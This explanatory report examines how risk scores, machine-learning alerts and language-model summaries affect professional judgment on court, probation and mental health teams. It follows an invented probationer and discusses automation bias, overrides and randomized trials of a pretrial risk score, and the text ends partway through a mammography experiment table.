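# AI decision aids and professional judgment on criminal justice and behavioral health teams

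## Care teams and the AI tools they use

Criminal courts, probation services and mental health services often deal with the same people. Someone who steals to pay for heroin may have a probation officer, an addiction counselor, a psychiatrist and a judge. Agencies have spent decades trying to bring these professionals together in care teams, which are groups of professionals from several disciplines or agencies who jointly decide on one person's treatment or supervision.

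Many of these teams now work with decision aids. A decision aid is any tool that gives staff a score, an alert, a recommendation, a summary or a draft while a person keeps formal authority to decide. A judge or clinician can still sign off on the software's output without using their own judgment. Staff may then accept wrong advice, lose skills or never gain them, and remain answerable for decisions they no longer really make.

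### Who sits on the teams

A treatment court is a criminal court that supervises people with addiction or mental illness through treatment, with a judge following each case in person. All Rise, the US organization that trains these courts, lists eight core team members in its *Adult Treatment Court Best Practice Standards* (2025): a judge, a program coordinator, a defense attorney, a prosecutor, at least one treatment professional, a community supervision officer, a police officer and a program evaluator.

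An invented case shows how a care team divides its work. Daniel is 34 and on probation for theft in a US county. He is dependent on opioids and takes buprenorphine, a medication that eases craving and withdrawal. He attempted suicide three years ago and now lives with his sister. The team discusses him every week, shortly before his court hearing. All Rise recommends a hearing at least every two weeks in the early phases, and weekly hearings for some people who have both an addiction and a mental disorder.

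Each member knows a different part of Daniel's life. The supervision officer knows whether he keeps appointments and what his home looks like. The counselor knows how strong his cravings are and how he talks about the suicide attempt, and shares only what the others need. His attorney may know about a relapse that nobody else knows about, and normally cannot reveal it without his consent. The prosecutor speaks for victims and public safety. The coordinator keeps the attendance and drug-test data. These gaps are deliberate, because Daniel will not be honest with a counselor who reports everything to the prosecutor. A summary tool with access to the whole file could show everyone what one member had good reason to hold back.

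The judge makes the final decision on sanctions, rewards and anything else that affects Daniel's liberty, and may not delegate it. But All Rise bars judges from ordering, denying or changing treatment without expert clinical advice, so a judge who doubts the counselor's view should get a second clinical opinion. The team takes disputed facts to open court, where Daniel and his attorney can respond, rather than settling them in its private meeting. Researchers have reported that crime fell about twice as much in courts where treatment professionals routinely attended both the meetings and the hearings. They compared courts rather than running an experiment, so the difference may arise because well-run courts are better at getting clinicians to attend. Still, the finding fits the idea that a team is valuable because its members know different things.

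A probation case conference has fewer fixed rules. The supervising officer usually calls it, and police, housing staff, treatment providers or children's services attend as the case requires. Each agency keeps its own powers. The officer can change how often someone reports and can start breach proceedings, but a court decides whether to revoke a community sentence.

Forensic mental health teams treat people whose illness is tied to offending or to serious risk to others. Psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, social workers and occupational therapists share the work. In England and Wales, a "responsible clinician" has legal charge of a detained patient's care. If the patient is under a court's restriction order, the clinician needs the justice secretary's consent to discharge them, though a tribunal can also order discharge.

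A crisis line team may be one counselor, sometimes a volunteer, with a supervisor available. The counselor knows little beyond what the caller says and has minutes to decide whether to send emergency help. In the treatment court, several people would have a week to catch a wrong alert about Daniel, but on a crisis line one person would have to catch it within minutes.

### Four types of tool

The tools differ in what they take in and what they put out, and they reach a case at different moments.

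| Type of tool | Takes in | Puts out | Where it enters Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points-based score | Answers on a form: age, criminal record, ratings of housing or drug use | A number or a category such as "moderate" | At admission to the court and at each reassessment |
| Machine-learning prediction | Large sets of past records, such as clinic visits and missed appointments | A probability, a ranking or an alert | Between meetings, when clinic software flags patients for follow-up |
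| Language-model draft or summary | Case notes, letters, a typed request | Prose: a digest, a draft report, a suggested reply | The day before the meeting, when the coordinator prepares a one-page digest |
| Meeting transcription | Sound from an interview | A transcript, usually with a summary | After each session with his probation officer, who checks and files the note |

The points-based tools are the oldest. Most produce a risk score, a number or category estimating how likely a person is to reoffend, miss court or come to harm. Treatment courts depend on these tools when deciding who is eligible. All Rise tells teams to make that decision using a validated risk tool and a clinical assessment, and to ignore personal impressions of a candidate's motivation.

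The prisons and probation service of England and Wales uses the Offender Assessment System, or OASys. Staff rate a person on a dozen topics, including accommodation, drugs, relationships and emotional wellbeing. One OASys calculator uses gender, age at first sanction, age at current conviction, number of previous sanctions and type of offence to estimate the percentage chance of proven reoffending within one and two years. Other calculators combine that result with staff ratings, such as those for temper control. Their scores therefore partly reflect the officer's own judgment and shouldn't be treated as an independent second opinion.

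OASys also includes structured professional judgment, in which a professional rates set factors and then forms a conclusion instead of adding up points. Daniel's counselor would be using it if she worked through a list covering his past attempt, his cravings and his housing, and then judged his suicide risk high this month because his sister is about to lose her lease. A points-based form would give the same total whether or not his sister was about to lose her lease, unless it included an item for that.

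Sources disagree about whether OASys is AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the official probation inspectorate, calls it a structured actuarial framework and not an AI system. *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily*, an article by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, describes it as machine learning. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a study by the research organization RAND, counts even rule-based risk instruments as AI, partly because people considered them AI when they first appeared.

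The inspectorate paper's description looks more accurate. Government analysts fitted the formulas to records of past reoffending, but the formulas do not adapt as staff use them, so analysts have to revalidate them when patterns of offending change. The label matters less to the team than it might seem, because an officer who reads "38 percent" on a screen cannot tell whether a fixed formula or a neural network produced it, and can trust either one too much. OASys is best treated as a statistical decision aid rather than as AI.

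Machine-learning predictions draw on more data, but it is often less clear how they were reached. *The Use of AI in Mental Health Services to Support Decision-Making* (Auf, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) includes in its review a Canadian tool for depression that combines treatment guidelines with a neural network that predicts each patient's chance of remission. Language models produce prose, and errors in prose are harder to spot than an odd number. Transcription tools now commonly include a language model too. A misheard word comes from the speech recognition, while a missing or invented sentence more often comes from the summary, so an officer who checks a note needs to look for both.

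### How much teams use them in 2026

In the Probation Service of England and Wales, AI mostly does administrative work. The case-management system, nDelius, has a language-model search that finds relevant case notes even when the wording differs. Staff have piloted ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The largest deployment by far is Justice Transcribe, which records and summarizes supervision meetings. It had handled over 150,000 meetings by 12 February 2026 (Ministry of Justice, *Justice Transcribe Data*, 2026). McClory-Tiarks and colleagues report over 800,000 from October 2025 to 2 June 2026. By 14 September it had handled over 1.5 million and reached over 12,000 officers (Ministry of Justice, *AI Action Plan Explorer*). The service's caseload was about 258,000 people at the end of March (Ministry of Justice, 2026).

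The evidence that these tools save time is much weaker than the evidence that they are used. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite a reported halving of note-taking time. An August release from the Ministry of Justice estimated a saving of about 200,000 hours by multiplying the number of meetings by an assumed ten minutes saved in each. The estimate made no allowance for the length of meetings or the quality of the summaries. None of these figures show how often a summary was wrong.

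McClory-Tiarks and colleagues also doubt the common argument that such tools improve relationships by reducing typing. Taking notes by hand may be part of how an officer engages with someone, and checking the tool's output also takes work.

The "administrative" category also includes tools that can influence decisions. The Ministry of Justice is piloting a version of the transcription tool in courts, where it drafts interview notes for pre-sentence reports, which probation staff write to advise judges before sentencing. If a draft leaves out a remark about a suicide attempt and the officer does not notice, the omission can affect the sentence. The software used for online check-ins is fully a decision aid, though for a narrow decision. It compares a video of the person on probation with a photograph on file and recommends whether they match, and a practitioner then verifies the result.

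A new system called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths is due to replace OASys, with a national rollout planned for 2026. The Ministry of Justice expects it to provide the infrastructure for more AI. The government's Independent Sentencing Review proposed AI tools to assess who is suitable for a community sentence and to predict breaches. For now, the most influential score in English and Welsh probation comes from a statistical formula. Staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments in one week of January 2025, according to figures Statewatch obtained.

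In the United States, agencies seem to have adopted AI for risk assessment before administrative work, the reverse of the order in England and Wales. Warren and colleagues describe risk assessment and prediction as the most mature and widely deployed class of AI in criminal justice, while agencies have been slow to adopt AI for scheduling, record keeping and training. The contrast is partly a matter of definition, because probation in England and Wales would have had AI for two decades under RAND's broad definition. American risk assessment tools include COMPAS and the LSI-R, which inform decisions such as placement and treatment, and the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score that researchers tested in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Nearly all are formally advisory. Nobody has comprehensive figures on how many agencies use which tool.

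Generative AI is now reaching American courts as well. In *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, Sawicki (2026) reports that courts are eager to use it but that training and rules are uneven. There is little evidence about AI use in treatment courts in particular. The Justice Speakers Institute, a consultancy, offers treatment court teams a course on risk tools, documentation support, supervision apps and GPS monitoring. The syllabus indicates which tools the trainer expects teams to encounter, but it is not evidence that teams use them.

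Behavioral health has many AI products, but few studies have examined them in use. Auf and colleagues screened 1,217 articles and found only 12 that examined AI decision support in real or simulated care. Five concerned depression, two substance misuse, and two suicide or mental health crisis. The tools fell into three groups: those that diagnose or predict, those that help select a treatment, and self-help programs such as chatbots. Because the review counts published studies, it doesn't show how many tools are in use. Its search ended in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't cover newer language-model tools, such as a copilot that suggests replies to crisis-line counselors.

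### What can go wrong, in Daniel's case

Suppose Daniel's reassessment returns a low risk score and a recommendation to move him from weekly to monthly reporting. The same morning, his sister tells the probation officer that he has stopped sleeping and has given away his tools.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the other evidence supports. The team would show it by relying on the score alone and dismissing the sister's call as an anecdote. This would be a serious mistake because the score estimates reoffending and has almost no bearing on suicide. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues trace the bias to an assumption that machines are more accurate or objective than people, and think heavy caseloads could make it worse.

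If the team then cuts his reporting to once a month, it makes a *commission error*, which means acting on wrong advice from a tool. An *omission error* is missing something because the tool did not flag it. For example, Daniel's clinic runs software that alerts staff to patients at risk of suicide. It raises no alert that week, so nobody asks him whether he is thinking of killing himself.

*Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a tool because it usually seems to work. Daniel's probation officer read the first forty meeting summaries line by line, found nothing seriously wrong, and now files them after a glance. The forty-first records that Daniel is taking his buprenorphine, when he had said that he stopped. Complacency and automation bias often occur together, but the remedies may differ, because the officer didn't check the summary, while the team saw evidence against the risk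 score and discounted it.

*Deskilling* is when a professional loses an ability by relying on a tool. Daniel's counselor used to be good at asking about suicide and hearing what lay behind a flat "I'm fine." After two years of asking only when the software prompts her, she does it less often and less well. No single meeting would reveal this, but it would show when the software was down or failed to prompt her.

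An *override* is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. For example, the judge keeps Daniel on weekly reporting after the counselor argues that the sister's call changes how the team should view his situation. Overrides can be mistaken, and they can be more lenient or more cautious than the recommendation. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that probation staff who depart from an algorithm's recommendation, particularly in high-risk cases, may face organizational or reputational risk.

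## How risk scores change decisions in court and on probation

The judge who kept Daniel on weekly reporting overrode a risk score. Most of what researchers know about such overrides comes from bail hearings, which happen much earlier in a case. Judges make thousands of bail decisions, each in minutes, and court records later show whether the person missed a hearing or was arrested again. The best evidence concerns the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many US judges see shortly after an arrest.

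### From criminal record to recommendation

Suppose police arrest Daniel for theft. He already has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date the year before. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the score's official guide, lists nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offense is violent, any pending charge, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

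The points produce a missed-court score and a new-arrest score, each from 1 to 6, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Daniel's pending charge counts toward all three. His missed hearing counts toward the missed-court and new-arrest scores, but a hearing missed three years ago would count only toward the missed-court score. His opioid dependence, his suicide attempt and his sister's offer of a room do not count.

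The PSA's weights appear to come from a regression, rounded to whole numbers for easy adding, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). That makes the PSA a statistical decision aid like OASys, although the researchers who tested it call it AI.

Each jurisdiction writes its own table matching risk scores to recommended release conditions, so the same scores can lead to a recommendation of release in one county and bail in the next. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation is either a *signature bond*, which lets the person go without paying, or *cash bail*, which requires a deposit first. The recommendation therefore combines a prediction with a local policy on how much risk to tolerate, and a judge can accept the prediction while rejecting the policy.

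### The Dane County trial

Dane County decided in 2017 to introduce the PSA and test it at the same time. The judicial officer at the first hearing received the PSA in a random half of cases and decided without it in the rest (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). The trial enrolled cases until the end of 2019. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40 percent of the enrolled cases, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

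The researchers could compute the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. The percentages below are calculated from counts in the preprint of the same paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Set cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
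| Set cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Set cash bail, all cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |
| Departed from the recommendation | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

The paper's best-known figure is that the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. This figure comes from cases in which the judge had not seen the score, so it measures how often an independent human decision differs from the formula, not how often a judge overrides it. Seeing the score reduced disagreement to about 24.5 percent, which is the 5.6-point rise in agreement that the paper reports.

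The overall bail rate barely changed because the judge became stricter with people for whom the formula recommended bail and slightly more lenient with everyone else. The judge still chose a signature bond in almost half of the cases where the formula recommended cash bail, but rejected only about one in nine of its signature bond recommendations.

### Selective labels

It is harder to say whether the score improved these decisions. A false negative, or *missed offender*, occurs when a judge grants a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again. A false positive, or *needless bail*, occurs when a judge demands cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

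Court records show when a released person commits a new offense, but they don't show when bail was unnecessary, because once a judge has set bail, nobody can see what the person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. People who got bail probably differ from released people with the same record, because judges also react to things that no database holds, such as a threat made at the hearing. The behavior of the released group therefore may not show how the bail group would have behaved.

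Randomization avoids this problem, but only for the *difference* between the judge alone and the judge with the score. In an example with invented numbers, a coin toss divides arrested people into two large, similar groups, each scaled to 100 people.

| Per 100 people | Judge alone | Judge with score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| Signature bond, then a new arrest (missed offenders) | 14 | 11 | −3 |
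| Signature bond, no new arrest | 56 | 55 | −1 |

Nobody knows how many of the 100 would be arrested again if the judge released them all. That number, *r*, is the same in both groups on average because the coin toss decided who was in each group.

Without the score, the judge missed 14 of these people, so the other *r* − 14 must be among the 30 who got bail. The rest of the 30, which is 30 − (*r* − 14) or 44 − *r* people, got bail needlessly. With the score, the judge missed 11 and 34 people got bail, so 34 − (*r* − 11), or 45 − *r*, got it needlessly. The score therefore caused one extra case of needless bail per 100 people, whatever the value of *r*. If *r* is 20, for example, needless bail rose from 24 cases to 25.

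In general:

change in needless bail = change in bail rate + change in missed offenders

Four more people got bail. On net, three of them would have gone on to a new arrest and one would not. Total mistakes fell by two per 100.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is, so Ben-Michael and colleagues give a needless bail an adjustable weight relative to a missed offender. In the invented example, the score leads to three fewer missed offenders and one more needless bail. That is an improvement for anyone who thinks a needless bail is less than three times as bad as a missed offender.

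The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If a defense lawyer told a client about a high score and the client behaved differently because of it, *r* would differ between the two groups. This was possible, since Griffin and colleagues say the lawyers on both sides also had access to the score, but the effect is unlikely to be large.

The method also treats each decision as independent, and Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this. They describe one judge who saw the score only in even-numbered cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge might discount a score that appears in only half the cases, or apply what they learned from it to cases without it. Either habit would shrink the measured effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted the analysis to first arrests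 to limit such spillover, but that mainly prevents spillover between cases involving the same defendant. The trial may therefore understate the score's effect in a county where every judge sees one in every case.

### What the trial found

Showing the judge the score did not significantly change how often the judge missed offenders, set bail needlessly or made mistakes overall. This held for men and women and for white and non-white defendants, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise. The results were similar when they separated cases by recommendation to test whether the judge could spot the wrong recommendations. The judge often overrode the recommendations, but the overrides were not reliably correct.

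Testing the score without a judge was harder, because no defendant in the trial got a decision from the formula alone. The researchers could see what happened when the formula recommended bail and the judge chose a signature bond, but when the judge set bail against the formula's recommendation, they could not see what would have happened under a signature bond. These cases made up only 7 to 9 percent of the total, so the researchers calculated the best and worst the formula could have done on them and reported the range.

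Even with that allowance, the formula alone would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge, without missing significantly fewer offenders. The researchers tried counting needless bail as anywhere from one hundredth as bad as a missed offender to 100 times as bad, and the data did not favor the formula at any weight. The data favored the judge once needless bail counted as about 1.8 times as bad as a missed offender.

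The county's table recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of people, while the judge imposed it on about 25 percent. Some of the extra needless bail must come from where the county set its threshold, and a more lenient table built on the same scores would have caused less of it. The result is therefore not purely a measure of how well the formula ranks people by risk.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge, with substantially more needless bail in every subgroup. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so this result may not apply to them. But a better model would still have only the same few facts, while the judge had a live hearing.

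### Why seeing the score mattered so little

The paper presents its numbers as an illustration of the method on interim data, but the final report found similar results. The PSA moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45 percent received a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58 percent when the judge did not. But 28 percent of people in the PSA group had a new arrest, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

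Griffin and colleagues' best guess is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. The rate of missed hearings rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. This is a common weakness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

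Their other explanation is that bail deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5 percent of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not under bail. The rest would act the same way whatever the judge decided. Showing judges the score changed a net of roughly 6 decisions in 100. If the deterrable 5 percent are spread evenly across cases, those changes would alter the conduct of about 3 people in 1,000. A trial of this size could not detect that, and a far more accurate score would face the same limit.

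A 2023 study in Federal Probation, the journal of the federal probation system, examined about 1.5 million jail bookings in Kentucky. It found no consistent link between time in pretrial detention and missed hearings, though people held for a day or more were less likely to face a new arrest. Because judges don't choose at random whom to detain, these correlations may not reflect the effect of detention.

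Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score estimates what will happen if the court does nothing, not whether intervening would help. They sort people into those who would stay out of trouble either way, those who would offend either way, those whom bail would stop from offending, and those whom bail would cause to offend. Two people with the same risk score can belong to different groups, and the court has a public-safety reason to set bail only for the third group. Likewise, Daniel's probation officer could not tell from a high score whether weekly reporting makes a new offense less likely or just makes Daniel miss work.

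### The same score in Utah

Imai and colleagues also report a second randomized trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Utah judges set bail from a file, with no hearing where the defendant or the lawyers could speak. They see the charges, a sworn statement from the arresting officer, the results of any record search they choose to run, and, in half the trial's cases, the PSA.

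Here the judges were much harsher than the formula. Without the score, they set cash bail against a release recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases. The formula recommended release in about 66 percent of cases, so judges rejected roughly four out of five of those recommendations. With the score, they set cash bail against a release recommendation in 46.1 percent of all cases.

Judges in Dane County departed from the recommendation mostly to be lenient, and judges in Utah mostly to be strict. The local tables and bail habits differ, and a judge who sees only a police officer's account may well be more cautious than one who sees the person. Yet agreement with the formula rose by almost the same amount in both places. By the published percentages, it rose from about 42 to about 48 percent in Utah, or 6 points, compared with 5.6 points in Dane County. These two trials in quite different systems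 suggest that a simple advisory score shifts about one bail decision in 17, on net, toward its recommendation. In Utah, this meant that the share of people released without cash bail rose from about 18 to about 24 percent.

### When judges follow a recommendation

Larger effects do occur. Kentucky judges already saw whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The economist Megan Stevenson first studied this reform as a whole in 2018. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) aims to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the rest of the reform.

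Albright compared the change among low-risk and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk cases, which got no new recommendation, and found that lenient bail rose by about 50 percent. But the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, and estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cutoff. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on misdemeanor charges with no risk factors, for whom the risk level would have given judges little if any new information.

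If judges had been using the tool only as information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions, because it contained no information they lacked. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation share the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed it, but carry all the blame if they release someone against it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate soon after. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

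This complicates the idea of automation bias. A judge who follows a recommendation out of fear of blame has not necessarily misjudged its quality. Training that judge to be more skeptical of software would not change what happens to judges who depart from a recommendation and turn out to be wrong, which is the real problem. Probation officers, who face the organizational risks that McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe, may have the same reason to follow recommendations and less protection than judges.

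### Overriding selectively and overriding well

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research so far does not suggest that judges over-rely on scores. They point to high override rates and to the lack of effect in Dane County. They also cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia, which introduced a risk tool in 2003 to steer low-risk people away from prison at sentencing. The tool's influence shrank over time, whereas growing complacency would have increased it.

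Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion holds against the strong claim that judges rubber-stamp whatever the software recommends, but the Dane County figures support it somewhat less than their review implies. They write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but that is how often the judge agreed with it without having seen it. With the score, the rate was about 75.5 percent. More importantly, a high override rate shows that people are not deferring, but not that they are judging well.

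In Virginia, a defendant's age, employment and marital status predicted whether judges were more lenient than the tool advised. Race also predicted departures from the tool's advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants. The same study estimated that following the tool consistently would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending. That estimate assumes imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. The assumption is risky because of selective labels: reoffending is observed only among people who were released, and they may differ from those imprisoned in ways the score doesn't capture.

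The most direct test of whether judges' overrides improve on an algorithm is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges in a US city by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

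A few judges, then, do know things that the formula leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The study covered only 62 judges, so its description of the best few is tentative. Earlier work on bail found a related error, in which judges gave the current charge too much weight relative to the person's record. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

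Recommendations can also widen a gap between groups because people follow them unevenly. A 2023 draft of Albright's Kentucky paper reported that lenient recommendations increased the difference in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges varied in how closely they followed them. The abstract of the 2025 version does not include this finding, so it needs confirming.

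In laboratory studies, risk scores have consistently had a modest influence, though the participants are usually members of the public rather than judges. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed their prediction in 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, people who saw the advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected their decisions about high-risk Black and white defendants differently.

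None of this rules out harm from a wrong score. In Dane County, a judge whose decisions improved with good recommendations and worsened equally with bad ones would look the same as a judge whom the score did not affect. Experimenters can tell these cases apart in a simulated clinic by deliberately giving wrong advice, but they cannot ethically do that to a person in jail.

### Police and parole officers

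Unlike judges, the officers who supervise people like Daniel don't have the advantages of deciding in public and with considerable independence. There is also less evidence about them.

British police assess risk in domestic abuse cases with a questionnaire called DASH. According to *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026), its designers meant it to structure a conversation with the victim, not to predict anything. In practice, the officer's grading decides who gets specialist help, and people graded standard or medium risk typically get little or none. One study found that officers' predictions based on DASH were not much better than chance. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which risk tools generally did better than unstructured human judgment. An agency that relies on officers to catch a tool's mistakes may therefore be relying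 on a skill they lack.

The study closest to probation comes from Georgia, where parole officers supervise people after prison. A score from 1 to 10 determines the recommended level of supervision, which is standard (1 to 5), high (6 to 8) or specialized (9 to 10), but the officer can choose another level. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores lay near a boundary between levels.

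| | Officer followed the score | Officer chose stricter supervision | Officer chose lighter supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,157 | 1,254 | 941 |
| Men | 86% | 93% | 86% |
| White | 43% | 35% | 42% |
| Average earlier arrests for violence | 0.92 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Average earlier felony arrests | 5.61 | 5.08 | 6.24 |
| New arrest within three years | 62% | 55% | 63% |

Officers overrode the risk score in about a quarter of cases, more often upward than downward. The people they moved up had more arrests for violence but fewer felony arrests overall, and the score already counts both. Officers may have counted violence twice. A more charitable and perhaps more likely explanation is that they cared about how bad a new offense might be, while the score estimates only how likely any new arrest is. People moved up were also more often Black, in a dataset that records only Black and white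 people, so race may have played a part, either directly or through the violence records.

The raw arrest rates are not enough to tell whether the overrides worked, because officers chose whom to override. Assamidanov and Powell use the random assignment of officers to parolees. Some officers are stricter than others, so similar people received different levels of supervision by chance. Comparing them, the study found that overrides to stricter supervision reduced new arrests, while overrides to lighter supervision had no significant effect.

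They interpret the drop in arrests as a sign that officers may notice things the score misses. But arrests would also drop if stricter supervision reduced them for anyone near the boundary, even if officers chose whom to override at random. The finding on overrides to lighter supervision is more useful to an agency with heavy caseloads, because it suggests that officers can sometimes supervise people less strictly than the score indicates without a measurable rise in arrests.

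The Georgia data also can't show how much officers defer to the score. Their decisions matched it in 74 percent of these cases, but they had a score in every case. In Dane County, a judge who had never seen the recommendation agreed with it 70 percent of the time. Without a comparison group of officers who decide before seeing the score, or never see it, the 74 percent agreement rate could equally reflect heavy reliance on the score or choices officers would have made without it.

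## Why clinicians accept wrong advice

Clinical researchers have run many experiments in which they deliberately gave clinicians bad advice, mostly in general medicine and a few in mental health. Clinicians usually accepted some of the bad advice, and in several experiments they also ignored much of the good advice.

### How advice displaces judgment

Suppose Daniel's counselor opens his file before a session and sees that the clinic's software rates his suicide risk as low. She has not spoken to him yet, so the rating becomes her starting point, and what he tells her only moves her up or down from there. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and they measure it by how far a person moves toward the advice:

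weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

If the counselor would have rated Daniel's risk 70 out of 100 on her own, the software rates it 30, and she settles on 50, the weight she gives its advice is (50 − 70) ÷ (30 − 70), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the software, and a weight of 1 that she adopted its number.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task after a two-week break with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own earlier judgment did. Giving the AI this much weight can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates usually beats relying on one, and the specialists became more accurate overall. But they replaced correct judgments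 with wrong ones at a rate of about 7 percent. Earlier research in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

Advice can also make clinicians less likely to look for contrary facts. A counselor who already has a plausible answer has less reason to ask Daniel why he gave away his tools. There is less direct evidence for this step, since most experiments record what clinicians decided and not what they looked at. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an earlier pathology experiment in which the AI sometimes repeated a specialist's mistaken estimate. The specialists then held on to the mistake, an effect the researchers called *false confirmation*. Daniel's counselor might likewise treat a low rating as a second opinion, even if the software had based it on her own notes.

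Clinicians may also be misled when a tool gives no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a tool that withheld its advice when it was uncertain. This reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed more cases, perhaps because they took the lack of advice as reassurance.

Finally, agreeing with a tool usually takes less effort than disagreeing with it. The counselor can accept the low rating with a click, but to override it she may have to write a justification, call a supervisor and answer for the decision if she is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when each correction took extra effort.

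A study of depression and ADHD care suggests how strongly AI advice can sway physicians. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 420 US primary care physicians an invented case. Each physician judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or an ADHD referral, then saw an AI recommendation and made a final decision. The table gives the share who changed their minds.

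| Physician's first view | AI recommended treatment | AI recommended no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| Good candidate | 4.6% | 21.6% |

The 66.7 percent figure overstates the AI's influence, because 18.2 percent of doubtful physicians switched to treatment even when the AI agreed with their doubts. The difference, about 48 points, is a better estimate. Advice against treatment moved physicians by only about 17 points. The case had no correct answer, so the study measures influence, not error.

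Only about 27 percent of the doubtful physicians who saw a recommendation to treat said they would have decided differently without the AI. Some may not have noticed its influence, and others may not have wanted to admit it. Ryan and colleagues suspect that fear of liability played a part, since a physician who declines a recommended treatment may feel more exposed than one who accepts it. They cite research in which physicians deferred more to AI advice, even wrong advice, when they knew the patient's file would show it. Kentucky judges appear to have had a similar reason to follow bail recommendations.

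### Complacency needs a track record

A clinician can show automation bias the first time they use a tool, but complacency develops over time as the tool keeps being right.

Accepting a summary without checking it can look like good time management. Suppose Daniel's probation officer needs three minutes to check a meeting summary, and one summary in 40 contains a serious error. The officer would spend two hours checking for every error found. If the software improved to one error in 400, that would rise to 20 hours, and the officer would have even less reason to check, though the remaining errors would be just as serious for the people they concern.

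*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up radiologists' trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
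|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
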